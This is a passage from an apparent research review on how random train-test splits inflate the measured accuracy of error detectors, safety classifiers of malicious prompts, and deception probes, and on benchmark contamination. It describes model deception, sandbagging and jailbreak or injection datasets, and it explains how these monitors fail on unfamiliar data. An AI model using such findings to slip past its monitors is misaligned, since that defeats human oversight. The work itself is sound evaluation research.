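This is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because the perturbation detector had the same change of procedure on the same questions and gained only 0.9 to 5.0 points. The comparison is not conclusive, since a neural network's scores may vary more from fold to fold than those of a strongly constrained logistic regression.

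The researchers also trained the detectors on ScientistQA and tested them on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings, which gives a rough check on which score to believe. With Llama, the activation network had an AUROC of 0.753 on these questions. This is far below the 0.904 from the random split and close to its grouped score on the questions with known facts, whichever version of that score is right. The perturbation detector reached 0.931, slightly above both of its scores on scientists. The new questions have a different mix of correct and wrong answers, so the agreement could be partly luck.

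### Shared financial documents

Wang found a much smaller effect on TAT-QA, a set of questions about tables in annual reports. Wang used 1,138 questions from 278 documents, about four per document. Splitting by question instead of by document inflated AUROC by up to 0.03. Wang reports only this maximum, not the inflation for each model. The main comparisons all use document-grouped folds.

Three points is small compared with the gains on ScientistQA, but not compared with the differences between methods on this benchmark. With grouped folds, the probe scored 0.732 to 0.751 on the three language models tested. A simpler method, asking the model whether its own answer is true, scored 0.696 to 0.726. Because this method requires no training, it cannot benefit from siblings, so a random split would have favoured the probe.

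### Shared rules in compliance cases

In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) looked for inflation in a detector of regulatory violations and found none on average. They used cases from the OmniCompliance benchmark in 20 domains, such as health privacy and financial regulation. Each case combines a written rule with a scenario that follows or breaks it. The researchers removed descriptions of the outcome, such as a fine, from the original cases.

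Their detector has very little capacity to memorise. It averages the activations of compliant and violating cases separately, draws a line between the two averages, and scores a new case by its position along that line. Beyond this, labelled data are used only to choose the layer and the threshold.

The researchers had split the data by case, and 68% of the test cases shared a rule with a training case. When they removed those cases from the test set, the average AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.962 over the 19 domains where they could calculate it. AUROC stayed the same or rose in 13 of those domains.

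The exception was foundational rights, where the AUROC fell from 0.909 to 0.731. In that domain, 84.5% of the test cases shared a rule with training, and removing them left only 31 of 200 (18 violations and 13 compliant cases). With so few cases, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.09 by a common approximation, so the drop is about two standard errors, which is not surprising in the worst of 19 domains. Sadhu and colleagues also attribute the drop to the small sample, along with a signal that was already weak on the full test set. The domain for European data-protection law had an even weaker signal but kept 97 cases, and its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.863 to 0.880.

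Small samples also inflate the average. Eight other domains had 30 or fewer cases left, and all eight had an AUROC of exactly 1. Each counts as much in the average as a domain with a hundred cases, so they could partly hide losses in other domains.

The researchers removed test cases but did not retrain the detector, so the two averages cover different cases. If cases with rare rules are easier, the comparison could hide some inflation. A stronger test would score the same cases twice, once with a detector trained on their siblings and once with a detector trained without them.

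Other experiments in the same paper make the null result more credible. A detector given only the rule, without the scenario, had an AUROC of 0.563, and random directions chosen with the same search reached 0.527, so the rule alone hardly predicts the label. Deleting the rule from every case and refitting the detector changed its AUROC from 0.952 to 0.955. The detector was therefore not using the rule's text, and recognising a rule from training would have helped it very little.

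Ruling out one shared source does not rule out others. Sadhu and colleagues also tested a simple classifier based on word frequencies on DynaBench, which has 543 test transcripts labelled for policy violations. The classifier's F1 score was 0.88 in cross-validation within these transcripts, but only 0.51 to 0.61, which they describe as near chance, when they trained it on the benchmark's separate training data and tested it on the same transcripts. The test transcripts evidently share some regularity that predicts their labels but does not hold in the training data.

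### What separates large effects from small ones

| Study and detector | Shared source | Average items per source | Change under exposure (AUROC points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, three detectors | Question | 10 | +0.8 to +13.3 |
| *When the Wrong Key Wins*, activation network, facts known | Person | 2.3 to 3.2 | +13.9 to +18.6 |
| *When the Wrong Key Wins*, perturbation detector, facts known | Person | 2.3 to 3.2 | +0.9 to +2.6 |
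| Wang, linear probe | Financial document | 4.1 | Up to +3 |
| Sadhu and colleagues, difference of averages | Rule | Not reported | −0.6 |

The largest gains come from clusters of two or three questions and the smaller ones from clusters of four and ten, so cluster size does not explain the pattern. This is plausible because a random split gives most items a sibling in training even when clusters are small. But none of the studies varied the number of siblings while keeping everything else fixed, so they do not show how much a second or a ninth sibling adds.

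The relation between source and label probably matters more. Shared rules barely predicted the label and, as one would expect, caused no measurable inflation. For questions, people and financial documents, the studies do not report how well the source alone predicts the label. Sharma and colleagues suggest that detectors recognise the question instead of judging the answer, but they did not test this directly. They could have done so by calculating the AUROC within each question under both splits. That measure would not show a gain that came only from knowing which questions are hard, but it would show a gain from near-copies of individual answers.

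Whether related examples have the same label or opposite labels also determines whether the leak raises or lowers accuracy. In Yen's data, where each example's two versions had opposite labels, the random split pushed accuracy at one layer below chance, although the best layer reached about 88%. Yen warns against using accuracy under such a split to choose a probe's layer. A developer who did so could discard a good layer because of the leak.

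Detector design clearly matters, because different detectors gained very different amounts on the same items, but it is less clear which feature of the design is responsible. The evidence on capacity, meaning how complicated a pattern a detector can fit, is mixed. The simplest detector in the table showed no inflation, but ACT-ViT, a transformer with a much larger input than LOTUS, gained less than half as much as LOTUS on average. ACT-ViT's training includes two standard measures against memorisation, whereas a random forest commonly keeps dividing the training items until it fits them almost perfectly.

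The detector's input may also affect the gain. When Sharma and colleagues ran ACT-ViT on 100 token positions instead of 20 with Qwen, its gain rose from 2.2 to 2.5 points on TruthfulQA and from 4.0 to 5.9 on TyDiQA-GP. These increases are small compared with the variation between splits. Access to activations is also not enough to produce a large gain, since the perturbation detector uses them too, in a heavily compressed form.

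The number of sources in training may be another factor. Averaged over the three detectors and two models, the gain was 3.2 points on TriviaQA, which has the most questions, and 7.7 on TyDiQA-GP, which has the fewest. Part of the difference is that scores on TriviaQA were often high already and had less room to rise. But for LOTUS, the split by answer also closed a smaller share of the distance to a perfect score on TriviaQA (28% to 31%) than on the other sets (43% to 57%). Training on thousands of questions may make it harder for a detector to memorise each one and easier for it to learn general signs of error. However, the gains on NQ-Open were as large as on TyDiQA-GP, even though NQ-Open has eight times as many questions. Many of the NQ-Open questions were unavailable for training with Qwen, which rarely answered them correctly.

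Two changes to the LOTUS experiment would separate several of these explanations. Researchers could limit each test question to one, three or nine siblings in training, replacing the others with answers that have the same labels but come from unrelated questions. They could also compare the random forest with logistic regression on the same 896 numbers under both splits. Sharma and colleagues tried logistic regression only with the split by question, so it remains unknown how much of LOTUS's gain comes from the forest and how much from the activations it receives.

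## How much do safety classifiers lose when a whole dataset is held out?

In a test with 17 datasets, classifiers of malicious prompts lost between 8.0 and 16.5 AUROC points when the test dataset was held out of training. Probes for deception sometimes lose more than 20 points. Some of this loss comes from shortcuts and some from real differences between datasets, and only a few studies can separate the two.

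### Why a pool of datasets gives away the label

The 17-dataset test comes from *When Benchmarks Lie*, by Max Fomin, and uses about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. These include plain requests for dangerous help, jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules), prompt injections (instructions planted in emails or other material that a model reads) and attempts to extract secrets. Fomin started with 18 datasets and merged a very small one into a larger one that used the same instructions. Of the remaining 17, six contain both malicious and harmless prompts, six contain only malicious ones and five contain only harmless ones, so in eleven datasets a classifier can get the label right just by recognising the dataset.

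The published dataset sizes and label shares are enough to estimate how well this shortcut would work by itself. A program that only identified each prompt's dataset, and scored the prompt by the share of malicious prompts in that dataset, would have an AUROC of about 0.97 on the pool. Predicting each dataset's more common label would get 90% of the labels right. On a new dataset, the program would have no share to look up, so it couldn't tell malicious prompts from the others.

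### Three scores for one probe

Fomin's main classifier is a logistic regression on a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. For Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary fivefold cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide, but 0.912 in leave-one-dataset-out cross-validation. The drop does not appear on the official test sets because their prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts.

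The gap appeared with all four language models:

| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Harder test prompts cannot explain the drop, because both methods test on the same pool. A shortage of training data cannot explain it either, because leave-one-dataset-out trains on at least 85% of the pool, while fivefold cross-validation trains on 80%.

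The way Fomin combined the scores may explain part of it. He pooled the predictions of 17 separately trained probes, whose scores were not on a common scale. The best threshold was 0.01 for some datasets and 0.73 for another. Within single mixed datasets, which avoid this problem, the AUROC for Llama ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

The loss in accuracy varied just as widely. On the six datasets with official test sets, accuracy was between 1.2 and 25.4 percentage points lower when the probe had not trained on the dataset. These differences are approximate because the two figures come from different samples. They also depend on a fixed threshold of 0.5, which a developer could adjust using some labelled prompts from the new source. Results for one language model did not reliably predict results for another. On one held-out dataset, accuracy ranged from 0% to 99% depending on which model's activations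 the probe used.

Fomin reports that the probe loses an average of 12.5 accuracy points on five mixed datasets, with a range of 3.4 to 22.2. The dataset does not reveal the label in these cases, which suggests that recognising the dataset is not the only problem. This average leaves out BIPIA, where almost every prompt is malicious. Including BIPIA raises the average to 41.1, but that figure cannot describe the main probe, which lost at most 36.9 points on BIPIA and less on the others. The 41.1 must come from another version of the probe, and the 12.5 may too. The official test sets also show large losses on some mixed datasets, so the conclusion doesn't depend on this one average.

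Holding out one dataset at a time also leaves some related prompts in training. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts had an exact duplicate in another dataset. All of these were harmless, such as common instructions, and he expects removing them to widen the gap. Training on one dataset can also improve results on a similar one. When he held out whole categories of prompts instead of single datasets, the pooled AUROC fell by another 2.8 points. In one category, made up of two closely related datasets, accuracy fell by 26.5 points.

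### Features that depend on one dataset

To look for the shortcuts, Fomin used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any given prompt. The one for Llama has 131,072 features, about 47 of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable pattern, such as role-play or the layout of an email.

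He then measured how much each feature's importance depends on any one dataset. First he trained a logistic regression on the features from all the datasets, which gave each feature $j$ a coefficient $w_j$. Then he left out one dataset $i$, retrained, and recorded the new coefficient $w_j^{(-i)}$. After doing this for every dataset, he took the smallest ratio of new to old:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

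A feature's *coefficient retention* is the smallest share of its coefficient that remains when any one dataset is left out. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 when all the datasets are present. Leaving out most of the datasets, one at a time, keeps it above 1.8, but leaving out one particular dataset lowers it to 0.06. Its retention is 0.06/2.0, or 3%, so nearly all its weight depended on that dataset. One of Llama's features had a retention this low. A negative retention means the coefficient changed sign.

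Fomin took the 50 features with the largest coefficients and called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 50%. Llama had 14 shortcuts (28%) and Gemma had 22 (44%). The share depends heavily on the cutoff. For Llama, it is 14% with a cutoff of 30% and 56% with a cutoff of 70%. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so a developer who checked only whether features separate the two classes would have trusted them.

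However, a feature can have low retention without being faulty. A feature that detects a real kind of attack will also lose its weight if only one dataset contains that attack. If two features carry the same information, weight may shift between them when the data change. And since retention is the smallest of 18 ratios, a single odd result can flag a feature.

Deleting the flagged features lowered the average AUROC on held-out mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

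He also trained a classifier to identify which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using the autoencoder's features and 89.1% using the last layer's activations, compared with 14% for always naming the largest dataset. A probe could therefore recognise the datasets, but this doesn't prove that it does, because datasets as different as emails and trivia questions would be easy to tell apart whatever the probe relied on.

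To examine more directly what the safety probe relies on, Fomin found the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets. They account for 9.2% of the length of the probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for 16 random directions. Removing them lowered accuracy on held-out datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random directions changed it by 0.02. The directions that identify datasets apparently also help to identify attacks, which would make it hard to remove the shortcut without hurting detection.

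### Standard fixes

Fomin tried seven methods of making the probe rely less on particular datasets. The table gives the change in accuracy on held-out datasets, for Llama unless marked otherwise:

| Method | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Delete the flagged shortcut features (Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Train against a second network that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Balance harmless and malicious prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
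| Give small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Give each dataset equal weight | −1.0 |
| Remove the 16 dataset-identifying directions | −1.75 |

Llama's accuracy on held-out datasets was 81.8% before these changes, so none of them comes close to making up the loss. Fomin did only moderate tuning, and better settings may exist.

Similar methods have also disappointed outside language-model safety. *WILDS* (2020) is a collection of ten datasets, most of which test a model on sources absent from training, such as new hospitals, countries or code repositories. The paper tested three training methods designed for such changes. They clearly beat ordinary training on only one dataset, where the difficulty lay in small subgroups rather than new sources.

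### Deception probes on unfamiliar datasets

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's honest and deceptive answers in role-play scenarios. They tested it on three other datasets, two about concealing insider trading and one about sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on the insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on the target datasets reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869.

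The paper leaves some doubt about which of the first two figures belongs to which insider-trading dataset. Either way, the loss was 6 to 8 points on one, 23 or 24 on the other, and 26 on sandbagging. The test answers were the same, so their difficulty does not explain the loss. But the higher figures come from cross-validation within each dataset, and they may be inflated if answers in the same dataset share a scenario.

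Training on several datasets reduces the drop in performance on a held-out dataset. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using six datasets of honest and dishonest statements. Probes trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the other five, and they did worse than chance in 6 of the 30 train-test pairings. Probes trained on five datasets averaged 0.850 on the sixth.

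Much of the remaining loss came from one dataset, in which the model denies knowing the answer to a question. The average without that dataset was 0.915. A classifier can't determine the label from the text alone, because "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows it.

This dataset also shows that good transfer can be misleading. Most of its honest answers claim knowledge and nearly all its lies deny it, so checking for a denial alone gives an AUROC of 0.916. One probe trained on other data scored 0.936 on the whole dataset but only 0.779 when Al Zami and colleagues compared lies and honest replies with identical wording.

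Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that different kinds of deception may also call for different probes. They had Gemma 2 9B process the same simple facts under instructions to be honest or to deceive, and trained probes to tell the two conditions apart. With generic instructions, the average AUROC over ten deception datasets was 0.689. They then wrote more specific instructions, including pairs for 16 kinds of deception such as evasion, bluffing and concealment. The best single probe averaged 0.721, while choosing the best of the 16 specialised probes separately for each dataset gave an average of 0.797.

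That last figure is partly due to luck, because they picked each winner by its test score. But when they picked a winner on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated a test set for each of the 16 kinds, and the matching probe beat the generic one on 12 of them. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in scores, and the choice of facts explained 2.5%.

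Even the specialised probes did far worse than probes trained and tested within one dataset, which reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The difference could come from dataset-specific shortcuts or from real features of each kind of deception that probes cannot learn from simple facts.

### Inflation or a different task?

This ambiguity is the main objection to leave-one-dataset-out, because holding out a dataset can change the task as well as remove the siblings. In Fomin's pool, a single dataset supplies the attempts to extract a password, so holding it out leaves the probe with no training examples of that attack. Labelling rules can differ too. A request for dangerous instructions is malicious because of its content, but a planted instruction can be malicious only because it appears in an email the model was supposed to summarise. A critic could say that the lower score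 measures performance on a different task and is no evidence of inflation.

As before, whether the lower score is the right one depends on how new the sources in deployment will be. The remedy for the gap depends on its cause. Better training data can remove a shortcut, but if the held-out dataset follows a different labelling rule, the classifier has to be given that rule.

Keeping the test items fixed rules out one explanation for a lower score, that the new source is simply harder. *WILDS* tested a system that finds ears of wheat in photographs. On the same test photographs, the system scored 63.3% when its training included some images from the countries where they were taken and 49.6% when it included none.

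Fomin's comparison has much the same design, and so does Yoo and Skapars's. Neither can show whether a classifier does worse on a held-out dataset because it lacks a shortcut or because it lacks knowledge of the task, since training on that dataset provides both.

A more informative experiment keeps the label definition fixed and changes only the suspected cue. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) did this for probes that detect harmful requests. The probes were over 98% accurate within their training datasets but much worse on unseen ones, and in some cases they failed almost completely. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of these requests as harmful. When GPT-4o also rephrased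 the sentences, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%.

The probes were evidently reacting to the form of the sentence. A different definition of harm cannot explain the result, since a question about bread is harmless under any definition. However, each probe was trained on one entirely harmful dataset and one entirely harmless one, which makes this shortcut as easy as possible to learn. Probes trained on a broader pool may depend on it less.

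von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, ran a comparable test on lie detectors. They asked models factual questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther, and kept the questions that produced a true answer and a false one. At first the system prompt (the standing instructions given to a model) revealed the label, because every false answer came with a role and every true answer without one. They then put both answers under the same role and scored the probes again. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B:

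| What the probe trained on | Prompt reveals the label | Same prompt for both answers |
|---|---|---|
| Facts under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| The same idea, with a different fitting method | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after instructed honesty or lying | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| True and false statements under the same instructions | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| True and false answers in the same conversation | 0.906 | 0.901 |
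| The team's own mixture | 0.980 | 0.976 |

The questions, answers and labels are the same in both columns, so neither a new topic nor a new definition of lying can explain the drops. The two probes that fell below chance were trained on data in which the instructions revealed the label. The two earlier probes that barely changed were trained on true and false answers in the same context.

The test does not completely isolate the system prompt. When the model is told to play a flat-earther, the true answer is also less likely and goes against the role. A probe that detects obedience instead of truth will therefore rank the answers backwards, which may be why two scores fell below 0.5. Von Klinski and colleagues included examples in their own training data where the true answer breaks an instruction, so that a probe could not use obedience as a proxy for truth. This suggests that changing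 the training examples can work where reweighting them fails, at least for shortcuts the developer has already identified.

Two datasets may still have something in common when transfer between them is poor. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes scored above 0.95 within each of their datasets, but probes trained on ordinary true and false statements scored only about 0.55 on two unusual kinds of lying. In one, the model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. In the other, the user expects false statements, so a true statement counts as the lie. This reverses the usual relation between truth and the label, so good transfer would be surprising.

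One probe trained on all the datasets together nevertheless did well on every one. A single linear rule can fit them all, but it may do this by combining a separate cue for each dataset. Such a rule may not work on a dataset left out of training. Ying and colleagues warn that even broadly trained detectors may miss new kinds of deception.

Yoo and Skapars have stronger evidence of a shared signal. They reduced the role-play activations to their 100 main directions of variation, then searched for a small set of directions on which a probe would transfer well. The search used labels from the target dataset, but they fitted the probe's weights only on the role-play data. With an average of 8 to 15 directions, the AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained on the targets.

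Weights learned from role-play can therefore detect deception in the other datasets, so a difference in definitions is unlikely to explain most of the original loss. The probe included useful directions but gave too much weight to others that worked only for role-play. A developer without target labels could not run this search, though. When Yoo and Skapars instead had a language model choose directions from descriptions of what each seemed to represent, they recovered 78% of the improvement on the insider-trading dataset but only 25% on sandbagging.

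A held-out test can also be too easy. *Rift* (2026) trained a lie probe on 12 facts from one subject, such as geography, and tested it on facts from science and history, where it reached an AUROC of 1.0. But every lie came from a prompt that opened with the same invitation to play a fiction game, while every honest answer came from a short, direct question. The researchers acknowledge that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. Holding out subjects could not reveal this, because the template appeared in both the training and test data of every split.

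## What happens when the language model itself has been trained on sibling items?

When a developer fine-tunes a language model on a benchmark's own training set, comparing random and grouped splits measures the inflation as it does for a detector. If the siblings were in a general model's training text, evaluators have to search that text, retrain models with siblings added, or disguise the test items instead. They have found effects ranging from zero to about 20 percentage points, though in several cases differences in item difficulty may explain part of the gap.

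### Fine-tuning on repeated purchases

Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, compared random and grouped splits on an accounting task. The input is a short description of a purchase, such as "DURACELL 2032 LITHIUM BATT 9CT", and the output is a standard product code. The data are 343,484 lines from California's purchase orders and 914,683 lines from Washington State agencies' purchases on Amazon. Offices buy the same things repeatedly, so under a random split about 61% of the test lines in each collection had the same text as a training line. The grouped split put all lines with the same text in either the training set or the test set.

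The language model in the study was DistilBERT, a small model with 67 million parameters, which Gupta fine-tuned on the training lines. The other three programs use word frequencies. Naive Bayes weighs each word as evidence for a code, the centroid method compares a line with the average line for each code, and the nearest-neighbour program copies the code of the most similar training line. All of them trained on at most 200,000 lines under either split, so a difference in training size doesn't explain the gaps. These are the accuracies for the most detailed codes:

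| Data and program | Random split | Grouped split | Inflation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, nearest neighbour | 43.0% | 34.5% | 8.6 |
| California, naive Bayes | 45.9% | 40.8% | 5.1 |
| California, DistilBERT | 43.8% | 40.4% | 3.4 |
| California, centroid | 23.3% | 21.9% | 1.3 |
| Washington, nearest neighbour | 87.5% | 79.5% | 8.0 |
| Washington, DistilBERT | 87.1% | 83.0% | 4.1 |
| Washington, centroid | 73.0% | 69.8% | 3.2 |
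| Washington, naive Bayes | 78.9% | 76.4% | 2.5 |

Across the four levels of code detail, inflation for the three word-based programs ranged from 0.8 to 8.6 points. DistilBERT's inflation was smaller than that of naive Bayes in California and larger in Washington. So there is no standard amount to subtract from a published random-split score, as Gupta also concludes. A program that always named the most common code scored about half a point higher under the grouped split, so a change in the mix of codes can't explain the inflation.

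The random split also hid which program was better. On the Washington data, the nearest-neighbour program led DistilBERT by 0.3 points under the random split, which is within the margin of error. Under the grouped split, DistilBERT led by 3.6 points, and it also led when Gupta split the data by date or by supplier. He trained DistilBERT only once for each setting, so these margins don't account for variation between training runs.

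Within the random split, Gupta also compared test lines whose text was in the training set with lines whose text was new. In California, Naive Bayes got 56.0% of the repeated lines right and 31.9% of the new ones. If siblings caused this whole difference, the inflation would be $0.582 \times 24.1$, or 14 points, because 58.2% of the test lines had a copy in the training set, but the measured inflation was only 5.1 points. The new lines tend to be things that offices rarely buy, and these are apparently harder to classify. DistilBERT's results also suggest that they are harder, since it got 29.6% of the new lines right under the random split but 40.4% of all lines under the grouped split, where every line was new.

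The lower figure can still be the relevant one. SpendSide, a commercial product that Gupta describes, first looks up each purchase among those the customer has already coded, and uses a model only when it finds no match. Reviewers accepted 32.4% of the model's 1,084 suggestions, close to the 31.9% for naive Bayes on new lines. Gupta founded the company behind SpendSide, and nobody independent has checked its figures. Acceptance rates at the three customers also differed by up to nine percentage points, so the close match may be partly luck.

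### Repeated questions and repeated queries

In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) had found similar repetition in three older benchmarks of factual questions, whose creators had split the questions at random into training and test sets. Between 58% and 72% of the test questions had an answer that also occurred in training. Annotators checked 1,000 test questions from each set and found that 28% to 34% were rewordings of a training question, usually with only one or two words changed.

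They then scored published systems separately on each type of question. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries:

| System | All questions | Reworded training question | New question, known answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion-in-Decoder, which looks up documents | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters, from memory | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
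| BART, from memory | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copy the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

BART, a language model that Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned on the training questions, did no better than the copying program. It almost never produced a correct answer that was missing from the training set, so memory accounts for nearly all its score. The drop for Fusion-in-Decoder is harder to interpret because questions with new answers tend to concern less common subjects, as Lewis and colleagues note, and nobody tested the same questions with and without their siblings in training.

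In the same period, text-to-SQL researchers found an even larger effect. Their systems translate questions into SQL, the language of database queries. "Which states border Texas?" and "What states are next to Ohio?" need the same query with a different state name, so the query is in effect a template. *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues, 2018) compared the usual split by question with a split that kept all questions with the same query template together.

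Advising, a set of students' questions about courses, has 22 questions per query. On this set, the accuracy of the best neural network tested fell from 70% to below 1%. On Academic, which has 1.1 questions per query, accuracy fell only from 81% to 74%. A simple program that picked a query from the training set and filled in the names reached 80% on Advising under the usual split, but it can't produce a new query.

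The errors show that memory explains most of the drop on Advising. When the correct query was new, 96% of the network's outputs matched another query in the dataset except for the names. On ATIS, a set of questions about flights, the network more often combined parts of known queries and still got 32% right. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues recommend reporting both splits. The split by question is appropriate if the dataset covers everything users will want to ask.

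Later benchmarks grouped items at a higher level. The survey *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) describes how Spider, which covers many databases, held out whole databases. *TrustSQL* (2024) labels test items by whether their query structure occurs in training, and *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) also ignores table and column names when grouping queries. *Battle of the Large Language Models* (2023) kept the split by query when comparing general models that were only prompted, although this could not control for their earlier training.

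### Semantic duplicates in a general model's training data

Outsiders can rarely search the training data of a general model, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for its model Olmo 3. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data (the examples that turn a raw language model into an assistant) and 1% of the text from earlier training. They looked for semantic duplicates, which they define as training items that are worded differently from a test item but teach a model enough to solve it.

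A neural network turned each text into a list of numbers, which a program used to find the training items closest to each test item. For each test item, a language model then checked up to 100 of the closest candidates in each of five training datasets for duplicates. It found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Standard filters, which look for shared strings of words or characters, removed only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones, even when all the filters were combined.

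This definition of a duplicate is broad, though. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two items pose different problems that the same algorithm solves. One MBPP exercise asks for the largest difference between the number of zeros and ones in any substring, and its duplicate asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. A student who solved the first after learning the second would have applied a known algorithm to a new problem, which most teachers would consider learning rather than contamination.

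Spiesberger and colleagues describe their percentages as lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But false positives raise the percentages. With 100 candidates per test item, a judge that wrongly accepts 1% of them would report a duplicate for 63% of test items that have none. Rechecking the accepted pairs with a second, stronger judge reduces this problem. The MBPP result is fairly reliable even so, since 90% of its problems had a duplicate as their closest match. For CodeForces that figure was 28%, so its total of 76% is less certain.

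The search also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic grids. The developers have since corrected this. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the rise. But this stage also gave the model general practice in reasoning, and an earlier stage without copies had raised the score by 10.4 points.

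### Training on half a benchmark

To measure the effect of duplicates, the team divided each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves. From MuSR they used 250 murder mysteries, each generated from a tree of facts and inferences, so they could write a new story around the same logic. For ZebraLogic they reworded the puzzles, and for MBPP they reworded the tasks and wrote new solutions. They also tested each model on a related benchmark, and trained separate models on the most similar non-duplicate items in Olmo 3's own data.

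All scores are percentages, and the last column gives the related benchmark's score before and after:

| Benchmark and training items | Before | Trained half | Other half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact duplicates | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, same logic in a new story | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3 → 29.3 |
| MuSR, similar items | 66.0 | – | 68.6 | 28.3 → 25.1 |
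| ZebraLogic, exact duplicates | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, reworded | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| ZebraLogic, similar items | 36.9 | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP, exact duplicates | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP, reworded with new solutions | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |
| MBPP, similar items | 46.4 | – | 48.8 | 55.3 → 53.1 |

On MuSR, the score rose by about 20 points on both halves but hardly changed on the related benchmark. The team calls this *shallow generalisation*, meaning that the model improves on the whole benchmark but not at the wider skill it is supposed to measure. A random split within MuSR could not detect this, because scores rise as much on the held-out mysteries as on the others. The shared source here is the benchmark itself, with its own generator and style.

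The other two benchmarks don't show this pattern clearly. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one version that also shuffled the clues and replaced the categories lowered accuracy by almost nine points on both halves. Exact copies did help, but Olmo 3 had already trained on many of the puzzles in both halves. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP items raised the score on HumanEval, a related benchmark, by 12 points, more than it raised the MBPP score, so the gain looks like real improvement in programming.

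Even the MuSR result is weaker evidence of shallowness than it appears, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on the related benchmark, True Detective, where guessing gives 24%. A model could improve noticeably at solving mysteries and still score near chance on a benchmark this hard. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend related benchmarks on which the model starts well above chance.

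They interpret the results with similar items as evidence that duplication, not mere similarity, causes the gains. But the items in Olmo 3's data closest to MuSR weren't very close, and a manual check found none that resembled a MuSR mystery. The held-out mysteries had no duplicates in training either, yet the model improved as much on them as on the rest. Training on items from the same generator seems to be enough to produce the gains. Training on new mysteries from that generator would test this directly, and the team already had the code to produce them.

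Some of the gain may also come from the worked solutions. Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, wrote the reasoning that Olmo 3 was trained to imitate. With reasoning from a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy after training on exact duplicates was 82.5% instead of 87.1%.

### How much training on siblings is realistic?

Half a benchmark is a heavy dose, so the team also tried a lighter one. They estimated from the MBPP search that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given test item. They then fine-tuned three base models, which hadn't yet had assistant training, on 10,000 ordinary examples. In a second version of the data, they replaced 500 of these with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. A third version contained 500 exact copies instead. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 mysteries was as follows:

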